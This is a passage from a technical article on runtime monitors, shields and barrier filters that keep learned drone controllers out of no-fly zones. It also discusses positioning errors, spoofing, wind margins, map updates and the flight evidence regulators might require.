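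These flights are good evidence that an independent monitor can work on a real drone. However, they used a conventional autopilot and, to avoid wrecking the drone, a forced landing instead of a power cut. Young and colleagues estimated that a rugged version of the device would weigh about 8 ounces (227 g), nearly as much as an entire 250 g drone.

### Checking the fallback plan during the flight

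Simplex needs a fallback controller that has been proved safe in advance. The proof is fairly easy for a drone that can brake and hover, but very hard for several aircraft avoiding each other. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed this requirement by having the monitor check the fallback's plan during flight.

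At each step, the learned controller outputs one command. The fallback controller generates a sequence of commands that begins with that one and ends in a state the drone can safely hold, such as a hover. The monitor simulates this sequence and, if it is safe throughout, stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, the drone continues with the sequence already stored.

Suppose the monitor runs every 0.5 s and the learned controller always commands the drone to continue at 15 m/s towards the zone.

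| Distance at the check (m) | Where the new plan would stop the drone | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 45.0 | 9.4 m short of the zone | Store the new plan |
| 37.5 | 1.9 m short of the zone | Store the new plan |
| 30.0 | 5.6 m inside the zone | Reject it and follow the stored plan |

At 30 m the stored plan is to brake immediately, so the drone stops 1.9 m short of the zone. If a bug made the fallback controller plan, at the second check, to brake at only 3 m/s², that plan would end 7.5 m inside the zone. The monitor would reject it, and the drone would follow the plan stored at the first check and stop 9.4 m short of the zone, earlier than necessary but legally.

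Mehmood and colleagues proved that, with this method, the drone always has a safe plan if it starts with one and the monitor accepts only safe plans. At every step, the drone either keeps its current plan or replaces it with another safe one. The proof requires no assumptions about the learned or fallback controllers.

The monitor needs an accurate model of the drone because it uses that model to judge each plan. If the model's braking rate is 4 m/s² but the real drone brakes at 3, the drone needs 37.5 m to stop from the third check and ends up 7.5 m inside the zone. Engineers can make the model allow for any braking between 3 and 4 m/s², but the monitor then has to intervene earlier on every flight. They also need a trusted low-level controller to carry out the stored commands, as Mehmood and colleagues point out for physical robots.

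A monitor could satisfy the safety theorem by rejecting every new plan, but then the drone would never reach its destination. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the learned controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe way out, the fallback finds that way out, and the monitor accepts it.

The main simulation used F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback controller was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 ft of each other. With the monitor and a required separation of 1,500 ft, the smallest distance was 1,602 ft for three aircraft and 1,500.5 ft for 15. The monitor also intervened less than the networks would have. In a four-aircraft case that was safe with or without the monitor, the networks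 alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 ft apart, while the monitored system kept them at least 1,600 ft apart and let them fly more direct routes.

Simulating so many plans takes time. The F-16 model ran on a laptop about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. A 60 s plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 s if the laptop simulated them in turn, but the system chooses a new command every 2 s. If a check doesn't finish in time, the aircraft follow their stored plans, which is safe but may take them away from their destinations. A single drone braking in front of a fixed zone needs far less calculation.

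### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller keeps control after a switch until someone intervenes, so a delivery drone that approached a no-fly zone too quickly would be stuck hovering beside it. Phan and colleagues let the monitor return control to the neural network, which they retrain while the fallback is in control.

They tested the method on a simulated ground rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The rover moved at up to 0.8 m/s and could brake at 1.6 m/s². At full speed, the fallback took over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. That distance allowed 0.2 m for braking, 0.2 m as a safety distance and 0.01 m for gaps between the rover's sensors. The network got control back only at 0.81 m. If both distances had been 0.41 m, control could have switched back and forth at almost every step.

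While the fallback drove, a program simulated what the network's own commands would have done and penalised the unsafe ones. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points, before and after the updates. The number of runs with an unsafe command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. However, after the first 20,000 updates, the network's average reward was lower than before retraining. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout.

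Retraining the network doesn't affect the monitor's guarantee. Engineers can separate a planner from its checker in the same way. In *Formal Development of Policing Functions for Intelligent Systems* (2017), Bogdiukiewicz, Butler and colleagues built a checker for a ground station that sends routes to several drones. They started with a simple mathematical model of the rule that drones must stay a minimum distance apart, then added detail in steps and showed that each step still obeyed the rule. Engineers can change the planner without verifying the checker again.

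The model also accounts for the delay between sending a new route and receiving the drone's confirmation, when the ground station can't tell which route the drone is flying. Both the old and new routes therefore have to stay clear of all other routes during the delay. A drone leaving a newly closed area needs the same care, because it may still be following its old route when the map changes. But a route checker can't detect a controller that strays from a legal route, so the drone also needs an onboard monitor.

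### Shields that correct single commands

A *shield* lets the learned controller fly the drone and changes only the commands that could lead to a rule violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to generate a shield automatically from a rule written in temporal logic and a simple model of the surroundings.

In a simple example, a strip of airspace leading to a no-fly zone is divided into 10 m cells. The drone's speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per turn. Each turn, it can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves at the new speed. A gust may carry a moving drone one cell farther. The rule is that the drone must never enter the zone.

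The method first turns the rule into an *automaton*, a set of states with instructions for moving between them. This rule needs only two states, "obeyed" and "broken". A rule that involves time needs more states. In one of Alshiekh's experiments, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the automaton has to count the steps.

The program then treats the flight as a game between the drone and the wind. It starts with every combination of distance and speed outside the zone, and crosses out any from which the wind can force a breach whatever the drone does. For example, a drone two cells from the zone at a speed of 2 can slow only to 1. It moves one cell, and a gust carries it one more, into the zone. The program therefore crosses out that combination, even though the drone is still outside the zone. It repeats the search until it finds nothing more to cross out.

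Finally, the shield permits a command only if every possible gust leaves the drone in one of the remaining combinations.

| Cells from the zone | At speed 0 | At speed 1 | At speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Hold | Slow | Lost |
| 3 to 5 | Hold, speed up | Slow, hold | Slow |
| 6 or more | Hold, speed up | Slow, hold, speed up | Slow, hold |

When the drone is five cells from the zone at speed 1, it is not allowed to speed up. It would still be outside the zone after the next turn, but a gust could leave it two cells away at speed 2, where it could no longer be sure of staying out.

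The shield can give the learned controller a list of permitted commands before it chooses, or correct its choice afterwards. The second method also works with a controller that has already been trained. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield forbids a command only if some behaviour allowed by the model could then force a breach. A crude model therefore makes the shield stricter. In the table, a drone hovering 20 m from the zone may not move any closer because the model's cells are so large.

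Shields for two grids, of 9 × 9 and 15 × 9 cells, took 2 s or less to build. Robots in these grids had to visit coloured areas without hitting walls or, in the larger grid, a moving opponent. Only the robots without a shield incurred penalties. In a simulated driving task, a car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while one with a shield never crashed.

Grids become impractical for real drones because the number of combinations grows quickly. Three coordinates of position and three of velocity, with 100 values each, give 10¹² combinations before counting the drone's tilt. The method still suits rules that involve only a few conditions, such as the order in which a drone must request permission, enter a zone and leave it.

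### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* does the same job without a grid. It is a number, *h*, that stays at or above zero as long as the drone can still avoid a breach. A filter then prevents *h* from falling too quickly. Ignoring the reaction delay, a suitable function for the braking drone is its distance from the zone minus its stopping distance:

*h* = *d* − *c*² ÷ (2 × 4).

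If the drone brakes at *b*, then *h* falls at a rate of *c*(1 − *b* ÷ 4). Suppose the engineer allows *h* to lose at most half its value per second. The filter must then ensure that

*b* ≥ 4 × (1 − 0.5*h* ÷ *c*).

| Distance at 15 m/s (m) | *h* (m) | Least braking allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60.0 | 31.9 | None |
| 45.0 | 16.9 | 1.8 |
| 35.0 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 28.1 | 0 | 4.0 |

If the learned controller commands 1 m/s² of braking at 45 m, the filter raises it to 1.8 m/s², but it leaves a command of 3 m/s² unchanged. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes the general version, in which a small optimisation finds the command closest to the learned one that satisfies every such condition. In this example the conditions don't affect motion along the edge, so the drone can keep flying beside the zone at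 full speed.

This is gentler than a Simplex switch, which goes from no braking to full braking in one step. But someone has to find a suitable *h*, and the optimisation has to be solvable each time it runs. Mehmood and colleagues warn that it can fail to find any command that meets all the conditions. Their design still has a stored plan if that happens, and a drone with a barrier filter should have one too.

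### Training with the monitor switched on

If engineers keep the monitor on during training, the controller may learn to depend on it. For example, a delivery policy that is not penalized for interventions may learn to fly at full speed towards a zone and rely on the monitor to brake.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers to study this. In their spacecraft tasks, the monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached its docking target, similar to NASA's closing-speed limit. They trained ten controllers for each method and tested each one 100 times, with and without the monitor. The results below are for the training algorithm PPO and a monitor that simulates a fallback controller.

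| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Docked with the monitor | Docked without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, both groups did much worse without the monitor. The penalty reduced this dependence but didn't remove it. In three dimensions, the penalised controllers did about equally well with or without the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence also varied with the random numbers used to start training, so testing one controller gives little information about another.

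The docking rate can also hide violations. With a different monitor, using a fixed formula for the safe region, controllers trained without a penalty still docked in 83 per cent of tests after the monitor was removed, but they broke a safety limit on an average of 155 of about 230 steps. Controllers trained with a penalty did so on about one step in 565.

Phan and colleagues found an even sharper difference when they trained controllers to balance a pendulum. In one method, the monitor replaced each unsafe command with a safe one, and the controller learned only from the replacement, so it got no information about what was wrong with its own command. All 1,000 test runs of the resulting controllers included an unsafe command. When the controllers instead learned from their own unsafe commands, with a large penalty, no test runs did.

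A monitor can still help with training. Alshiekh's shielded controllers generally learned faster, and *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that controllers for pendulum, cart-and-pole and quadrotor tasks did worse without a monitor. These controllers choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Without the monitor, the quadrotor's average wait fell from 0.281 to 0.222 s, and one measure of how far it strayed from its target state tripled. However, the comparison removed both the monitor and the penalty for interventions, so it can't show which change was responsible.

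Hamilton and colleagues found that the most reliable method overall was to train the controller with a penalty for violations and without a monitor. This is practical for drones because they can train in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. Engineers can add the monitor after training and keep it on in flight.

Good training matters even when the monitor works well. Suppose the monitor fails on one intervention in 10,000. A controller that needs an intervention on every flight will cause a breach about once in 10,000 flights. If it needs an intervention on only one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, breaches fall to about one in 10 million flights. An operator should therefore record every intervention, because a rising count can be a sign that the controller is getting worse long before the drone breaks a rule.

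### When no command is safe

A monitor can keep a drone safe only if the drone starts in a recoverable state. If the drone is 20 m from a zone at 15 m/s, even immediate braking leaves it 8 m inside. The fallback controller then needs a different goal, such as entering as little of the zone as possible. Swerving may be better than braking if the zone's corner is close. A drone that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² moves 3.6 m to the side before it reaches the boundary, so it misses the zone if the corner is closer than that.

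Alshiekh's shield has a dangerous gap because it has to work only in conditions that fit its model. If a gust carries the drone two extra cells when the model allows one, the game used to design the shield counts as won, and the shield permits every command from then on. An engineer should override that part of the design and make the drone brake or land whenever its surroundings stop matching the model.

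Two rules can also conflict even when the drone could obey either one alone. Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s diagonally into a corner of its keep-in zone, where two edges meet at a right angle. It approaches each edge at 10.6 m/s. A monitor that checks each edge separately, assuming 4 m/s² of braking, calculates that the drone can stop in 14.1 m. But the drone can brake at only 4 m/s² in total, or 2.8 m/s² against each edge, so it needs 19.9 m. If it starts braking 14.1 m from both edges, it must cross at least one of them. The monitor has to calculate the limits for both edges together, or assume the weaker braking near corners.

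Other conflicts require someone to rank the rules so that the monitor can drop the least important one. Cutting the power may keep a drone out of a prison's airspace but drop it on a crowd. Staying out of a zone may keep it in the path of a helicopter. A program that generates shields can find such conflicts before take-off, because it reports when no shield satisfies all the rules from some starting state. Protecting people should come first, but a regulator should set the order.

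A zone can also appear around a drone during the flight. Safeguard loads its zones before the flight, so it can't respond. A monitor that receives updates would detect that the drone is already in breach, but a fallback that brakes and hovers would keep the drone inside the zone. In the invented chemical plant TST-001, a drone hovering at (100, 150) is 79 m from the nearest edge and could be outside in about 7 s. If an authority closes the airspace around a stadium without notice, a drone at the centre needs more than six minutes at 15 m/s to fly the three nautical miles to the edge.

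The rule for a new zone has to give drones already inside it time to leave, for example "if the zone becomes active, then eventually[0, 400] outside it". The monitor can treat that deadline as a constraint and choose the shortest route that avoids other zones. If the battery won't last for that route, the drone has to land inside the zone. When a closure protects firefighting aircraft, landing at once may be safer than several minutes of legal flight towards the edge, so the authority should specify whether drones should leave or land when it publishes the zone.

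## Whether the guarantees survive wrong positions, wind and outdated maps

A monitor that brakes 35.6 m from a no-fly zone protects the zone only if the drone is actually 35.6 m away and flying at 15 m/s, and its stored boundary is current. Proofs made before take-off rely on the same three assumptions. Engineers cannot tell from the monitor's code whether the satellite receiver will be off by 10 m during a flight.

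### Satellite positioning errors

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites. According to the US government's *GPS Accuracy*, smartphones are typically accurate to within 4.9 m under an open sky, while receivers that use two frequencies or a correction service can be accurate to within a few centimetres. Accuracy is worse near buildings, bridges and trees, which block or reflect the signals.

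A reflected satellite signal travels farther than a direct one, so the receiver overestimates its distance from the satellite. In a test among tall buildings, *Geometrical portrait of Multipath error propagation in GNSS Direct Position Estimation* (2025) traced a position error of 46.1 m to one satellite whose distance appeared 39.7 m too long. With an error that large, a drone that calculates it is 40 m outside a zone could already be 6 m inside it. The 46.1 m error is not typical, because it comes from the worst part of the test and from an unusual positioning method.

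To allow for position error, Balachandran and colleagues add twice its standard deviation to the braking distance in their NASA geofence. With a standard deviation of 2.5 m, that adds 5 m. If the errors follow a normal curve, about one reading in 44 still overstates the drone's distance from the zone by more than 5 m. Raising the allowance by about 4 m, to 9.3 m, would reduce the share of readings it fails to cover to one in 10,000. But a 46 m error is 18 standard deviations, which a normal curve would practically never produce, so in a city the engineer has to measure how often large errors occur.

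### Jamming and spoofing

A jammer drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise. The receiver then gives no position, so the software can at least detect the problem. It can still calculate the drone's position from the motion sensors for long enough to stop the drone, but not to finish a delivery, because the error grows with the square of the time. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² becomes a position error of 5 m after 10 s and 180 m after a minute.

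*Spoofing* is harder to detect. The attacker transmits false satellite signals stronger than the real ones, so the receiver calculates whatever position the attacker has chosen. Civilian GPS signals have no authentication or encryption to prevent this, as *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains. Attacks on crewed aircraft are increasing, and *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) links several of them to political tensions in Europe.

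If an attacker shifts a drone's calculated position 40 m back from the edge of a prison's no-fly zone, the monitor brakes too late. The log shows the drone stopping 2 m outside the zone when it is actually 38 m inside. The robustness calculated from the log is +2 m, so the operator's records show a legal flight. An attacker could also shift the calculated position into a zone, so that the fallback controller stops or lands a drone that was flying legally.

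Many receivers check whether their satellite signals agree. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time, and can use any others for this check. The check can expose a single reflected signal, but an attacker who fakes all the signals consistently can pass it. Most of the defences proposed for single drones also ignore shifts of up to 10 m, because they look like ordinary errors. With a 5 m allowance for position error, a 10 m shift is enough to put the drone 5 m inside a zone.

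### Independent position sources

Young and colleagues argue that a monitor needs better positioning than the autopilot it supervises. Adding a second satellite system isn't enough, because different satellite systems share many weaknesses. The team's Safeguard device uses a ground-based radio system, but someone has to install transmitters wherever the drone flies.

Existing radio towers would be cheaper but much less accurate. *NLOS-Aware TDOA-Based UAV Localization* (2026) located a drone from differences in the travel times of radio signals between it and several towers. The median horizontal error was 33 m at a height of 100 m and 52 m at 40 m, where trees and buildings blocked more of the signals. The median error was 510 m when only one tower was in direct view. Towers are therefore too inaccurate to keep a drone just outside a zone, but they could reveal an attack that falsifies the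 drone's position by a kilometre.

Software can detect smaller shifts by comparing the motion in camera images with the motion the satellite receiver reports. *Fast, Reliable, and Secure Drone Communication* (2021) describes a test in which a DJI Phantom 4 used its camera and motion sensors together to detect spoofing within 10 m and 250 ms. An attacker who shifts the reported position slowly would be harder to catch.

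Wrong positions weaken runtime assurance more than the other three views, because a monitor that intervenes only at the last safe moment leaves no margin for position error. A policy trained to slow down 100 m from a zone has some margin, and a pilot who can see the drone may notice that it is over the wrong field.

### Estimating the risk of a breach

Sensors on the ground can track a drone without relying on its satellite receiver. In *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use such sensors to estimate whether someone else's drone is about to enter a no-fly zone. Their method combines STL with a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the drone's position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement.

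The filter combines its prediction with a measurement, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. Suppose it predicts that a drone is 40 m from a zone, with a standard deviation of 4 m, and a radar measures 35 m, with a standard deviation of 3 m. The filter's estimate is 36.8 m, with a standard deviation of 2.4 m, which is smaller than either of the other two.

Nobody on the ground knows what the drone will do next, so Yan and colleagues run six filters at once. One assumes constant speed, one assumes constant acceleration, and four assume steady turns. The program combines their estimates, weighting each by how well it fits the measurements. It also uses the drone's STL robustness to adjust the probability it assigns to a switch from one kind of motion to another.

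The program then predicts the drone's position up to 1 s ahead. For each step it calculates a region that should contain the drone with 95 per cent probability, and enlarges every zone by the size of that region. Robustness, ρ, is the distance from the enlarged zone, and the risk score is

1 − ρ ÷ 0.2, or zero if that is negative.

A robustness of 0.1 therefore gives a score of 0.5, which triggers the lowest of three warnings. The other two come at 0.7 and 0.9. The score depends on the chosen threshold of 0.2, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70 per cent chance of a breach.

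Yan and colleagues tested the method indoors with four small zones. They recorded the drone's true path with a motion-capture system and used the recording to simulate three sensors. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the median position error was 0.026, presumably in metres, and the combined filter was more accurate than any of the six filters alone. In the flight they show, the warnings began while the drone was still outside the zones.

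The test doesn't show whether STL helped, because it includes no run of the combined filter without STL. Yan and colleagues also don't report the false-alarm rate or how early the warnings came. A one-second prediction suits a small room, but a drone at 20 m/s that needs 60 m to stop would need a prediction at least 3 s ahead. The filters assume that measurement errors average out to zero, so an onboard version fed spoofed positions would calculate a low risk with high confidence.

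### Wind and the braking distance

Suppose the drone in the braking example holds an airspeed of 15 m/s and picks up a 5 m/s tailwind, which raises its ground speed to 20 m/s. If it can still brake at 4 m/s² and its position may be wrong by 5 m, the margin it needs almost doubles.

| Part of the margin | No wind, exact position | 5 m/s tailwind, 5 m error |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting for 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 10.0 m |
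| Braking at 4 m/s² | 28.1 m | 50.0 m |
| Position error | 0 m | 5.0 m |
| Total | 35.6 m | 65.0 m |

The wind accounts for 24.4 of the extra 29.4 m, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A monitor that uses measured ground speed includes the extra distance from wind, but a fixed buffer of 35.6 m doesn't. The monitor still has to allow for gusts that arrive after it starts to brake. If a gust reduces the braking to 3.5 m/s², the drone needs another 7 m.

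The *Volume planner instructions* from dipul, Germany's official drone platform, list similar figures for operators to enter: satellite error, reaction time, the error in holding a position, the error in the map, and any extra distance the operator wants. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, based on the German authority's guide, adds the errors to the reaction and braking distances. If the drone holds its position to within 3 m and the map is accurate to 1 m, the 65 m margin becomes 69 m. The calculator uses wind speed to calculate the area where a failed drone might fall, but not the braking distance. An operator who entered airspeed as the drone's maximum speed would therefore leave out the 24.4 m.

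A parachute needs a much larger allowance. From a height of 100 m, a drone descending at 4 m/s takes 25 s to land, and a 5 m/s wind carries it 125 m. The simplest European rule makes the ground safety buffer as wide as the drone is high, which is 100 m here. EASA lets operators calculate a more accurate buffer if they account for wind, delays and how the drone behaves when the parachute opens.

Wind is most damaging to proofs made before flight, because a proof for tailwinds of up to 5 m/s doesn't cover a gust of 6 m/s. As a sensible precaution for Safeguard, Young and colleagues were exploring assuming stronger winds than forecast and forbidding take-off in winds above a set limit. A regional forecast may still miss a gust between two tall buildings.

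### What the margins cost in a city

Larger margins are the simplest way to handle all these errors, and in open country they have little effect on where drones can fly. In a hypothetical city with a 50 m square no-fly zone every 200 m in both directions, the zones themselves cover 6.25 per cent of the map. The table shows the coverage with the margin for each ground speed added, including 5 m for position error.

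| Ground speed (m/s) | Margin (m) | Share of the map closed | Gap between neighbouring zones (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.6 | 12% | 129 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 21% | 105 |
| 15 | 40.6 | 40% | 69 |
| 20 | 65.0 | 72% | 20 |

Margins of 75 m would meet and close every route through the city. At 20 m/s, increasing the allowance for reflected signals from 5 m to 20 m would be enough to cause this.

The operator can reopen most of the city by slowing the drone to 10 m/s, which increases the time for a 2 km flight from 100 s to 200 s. The table's figures are also pessimistic for a monitor that limits only the closing speed. Larger margins therefore work well against wind but poorly against spoofing, because the attacker can choose a larger shift.

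### Outdated maps

EN 4709-003, the European standard for geo-awareness, assumes that zone data needs no update during a flight. A related standard for keep-in zones also has the pilot upload the limits before take-off, according to iTeh Standards. An earlier draft of the geo-awareness standard, ASD-STAN's *Aerospace series Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023), also assumed that someone had checked the data against the EU's common format.

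A format check can catch a missing field but not a wrong value. If someone rounds a corner's latitude to three decimal places, the file still passes, although the corner may move by up to 56 m. For Safeguard, Young and colleagues used an aviation standard that treats format as one of seven data qualities. The others are accuracy, resolution, completeness, timeliness, a traceable history of changes, and confidence that nothing has corrupted the data.

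Up-to-date maps matter most for temporary restrictions, which can appear within hours, for example over a wildfire. A map downloaded once a day is on average 12 hours old when used, while one downloaded just before each 20-minute flight is on average 10 minutes old during the flight. The standard's assumption is reasonable for short flights if operators download the data each time and authorities publish it promptly. It is much weaker for a drone that surveys pipelines for several hours.

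Map updates sent during a flight can be forged or arrive late. A forged update could open a prison's airspace or ground a whole fleet, so the software has to verify who sent it. If an update takes 30 s to arrive, a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 600 m in that time and may need a new plan as well as a new map. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) demonstrated, in real and simulated flights, a system that replaces a drone's mission in the air and guarantees that the change is correct, even if the new mission divides the map differently. The guarantee covers only the plan, so the drone still needs room to brake or turn.

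Outdated maps weaken the case for holding the operator responsible for compliance, because the software can't warn about a zone missing from its data and the operator can't download a restriction that the authority hasn't published. They affect the technical methods less. A monitor works again as soon as it has the new boundary, and a proof of how closely the drone follows its path doesn't depend on the map.

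### Monitors that check the assumptions

Margins and probabilities both require the engineer to know in advance how bad conditions can get. Software can instead check during the flight whether the assumptions still hold. In 2021, Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues built monitors that continuously calculate new values from sensor readings (*Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions*). Engineers can work out beforehand how much memory each monitor needs, which is useful on a small onboard computer.

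In real flights with a Parrot quadcopter, one monitor recorded whether the drone entered a no-fly zone and how far it went in. Another checked whether the drone was level enough for its camera to cover the area it was searching. Both monitors only logged their results for the team to examine after landing.

The monitors that responded to wind were tested only in simulation, on a fixed-wing aircraft patrolling three locations. They predicted its path from the current wind and adjusted its airspeed to keep its ground speed near 21 m/s. As the wind strengthened, the aircraft was on course to miss a location by more than 100 m, so the planner calculated a new route. When the wind became too strong for rerouting to work, the aircraft returned to its launch point.

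Aircraft manufacturers have begun to use this kind of software. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) integrated monitors for hazards and system faults into Volocopter's electric aircraft under strict aviation standards, as they describe in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*.

A similar monitor could help the braking drone long before it reached a zone. Whenever the drone slowed down, the monitor would compare its commanded deceleration with its actual deceleration. If the drone managed only 3 m/s² instead of 4, the monitor would raise the assumed braking distance at 20 m/s from 50 to 67 m. This would work whether the shortfall came from the wind, the load or a weak learned controller.

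Checking the position is more difficult. Zudaire's no-fly-zone monitor uses the drone's own position readings, so it would not detect a spoofing attack unless it also had an independent source of position. The drone's response to an alarm must also not depend on the assumption that failed. A drone that uses a spoofed position to return home will fly to the wrong place, so it would do better to brake using its camera and motion sensors, then land if the ground below is clear.

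False alarms also add up quickly. At ten checks a second, a 20-minute flight has 12,000 checks. If one check in 100,000 wrongly raises an alarm, and the errors are independent, about 11 per cent of flights end early unnecessarily.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

To measure position error, researchers need to fly ordinary drone receivers along city routes at normal heights, beside a far more accurate reference. How often the error exceeds 10 or 20 m, and for how long, matters more than the average. If such errors occur on fewer than one flight in 10,000, a modest margin is enough for a monitor. If they occur every day on certain streets, drones there need a second position source. Researchers also need separate spoofing trials, in which an attacker slowly shifts the reported position, to find the largest shift that escapes detection.

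Operators could check a proof's assumptions about wind by recording how strongly each drone brakes in gusts. A single flight with weaker braking than the proof assumes would show that its model is wrong, while many flights with at least the assumed braking would support the model.

For maps, authorities could publish four timestamps for every temporary restriction: when they decided on it, when they released the data, when the restriction took effect, and when drones received the data. If nearly all the data reaches operators at least half an hour before the restriction takes effect, a 20-minute delivery flight doesn't need updates in the air.

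The four approaches also need a direct comparison. Researchers could test the same drone under each approach with the same position errors, gusts and late zone updates, then count how often it entered a zone, measure how far it went in, and count how often it stopped unnecessarily.

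## What evidence of compliance should satisfy a regulator

Regulators have to approve drones before anyone has run such a comparison, so they must decide what evidence to require from a manufacturer or operator. The simplest evidence is a long record of flights that broke no airspace rules.

### How many flights are enough

Suppose a drone enters a no-fly zone on a fraction *p* of its flights. If the flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a breach is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. For small *p*, that means

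e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* ≈ 3.

Under the 3/*n* rule, if a fleet completes *n* flights without a breach, a regulator can be about 95% confident that the breach rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 flights without a breach, or 150 days for a fleet of 100 drones that each fly 20 times a day. A breach during the trial doesn't rule out the claim, but the fleet then has to fly for longer.

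| Breaches during the trial | Flights needed to claim fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

The operator has to fix the number of flights in advance, because stopping whenever the record looks good tends to understate the breach rate.

The choice of routes matters as much as the number of flights. If only one flight in 50 passes close to a zone, just 6,000 of the 300,000 flights could have caused a breach, and the upper bound on the breach rate for those flights is 1 in 2,000. An operator who then opens a route beside a prison, where every flight passes close to the zone, can claim only the 1 in 2,000 bound for that route. A regulator should therefore ask for the number of approaches to a zone as well as the number of flights.

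Flight testing alone can't provide enough evidence for full-size aircraft. Airliner manufacturers usually have to show that a catastrophic failure is likely less than once in a billion flight hours, and by the 3/*n* rule, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, warn that traditional verification of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, but that figure is doubtful because the study they cite is about miles driven by self-driving cars.

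### Retraining and simulation

Retraining restarts the count of flights because the earlier ones are evidence only about the old policy. Alvarez and colleagues saw a program lose much of its ability to avoid hazards while it was learning to save energy, so a regulator can't assume that an improved policy is at least as safe as the last. If the fleet of 100 drones receives a new policy every month, each version makes about 60,000 flights, which can support a bound no lower than 1 in 20,000.

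An engineer could keep part of the old policy's record as evidence by proving that the new policy's commands never differ from the old one's by more than a small amount. An easier check is to feed the new policy the sensor readings from past flights and compare its commands with the recorded ones. This catches large differences, but it can't show where the new policy would have taken the drone next, because the readings were recorded along the old policy's path.

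Simulation makes large numbers of test flights practical. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time could complete 300,000 flights of 20 minutes in 100 hours. But the resulting bound applies to the simulated drone, and some breaches may have causes that the simulator omits or reproduces poorly, such as the camera-positioning errors behind some of the Delft racing drone's crashes.

Only real flights can show how often events occur that the simulator can't produce. If 3,000 real flights include no such event, a regulator can be about 95% confident that these events occur on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000. Without some other argument, millions of simulated flights can't support a stronger claim than that.

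Simulation can reasonably substitute for real flights on a narrower question, such as how far the drone travels while braking in different winds and with different loads. The engineer predicts the stopping distances in the simulator, measures them on a few hundred real flights, and uses the simulator only over the range where its predictions match the measurements. Position errors should come from recordings of real receivers, not from a normal distribution.

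### Searching for the worst flight

Random flights are an inefficient way to find rare faults, so *falsification* searches for them deliberately. A search program flies the drone in a simulator, calculates the flight's robustness (the margin by which it satisfies an STL formula), changes the conditions, and keeps the changes that reduce the margin. If the margin becomes negative, the program has found a breach.

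Suppose a geofence always starts to react 65 m from a zone, which is just enough distance for a drone with a 5 m/s tailwind, braking of 4 m/s² and a position error of 5 m to stop before the zone. The search program may vary the tailwind from 0 to 5 m/s, the position error from 0 to 5 m, and the braking from 3.5 to 4 m/s².

| Trial | Tailwind (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Position error (m) | Margin (m) |
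|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.9 | 1 | 23.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 1 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.9 | 4 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.9 | 4 | −0.3 |

The margins show that wind matters most. A pass-or-fail test would have reported only three passes, with no indication that the program should try a stronger wind. If the search continues, it reaches the worst case, in which the strongest wind, weakest braking and largest error put the drone 7.1 m inside the zone.

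The best-known use of this idea on drone software is *PGFuzz* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021). *Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Kim and colleagues took statements from the documentation of three autopilots, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, and turned them into 56 policies in temporal logic. According to ArduPilot's documentation, for instance, the parachute should open only if the motors are armed, the drone is not in one of two acrobatic modes, it is not climbing, and it is above a minimum height. As a formula, this is

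always (if the parachute opens, then all four conditions hold).

PGFuzz changes user commands, configuration settings and conditions such as wind, and measures how close the simulated vehicle comes to violating a policy. It first analyses the autopilot's code to find which inputs can affect each policy, then varies only those. It found 156 previously unknown bugs, and the developers acknowledged 106 of them.

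These autopilots were all conventional software, not neural networks. Engineers would use this kind of software as the trusted fallback for a learned controller, so a regulator should ask for the same search on the fallback. The policies came from manuals rather than airspace law, but the method would work equally well with an airspace rule such as "always outside the zone".

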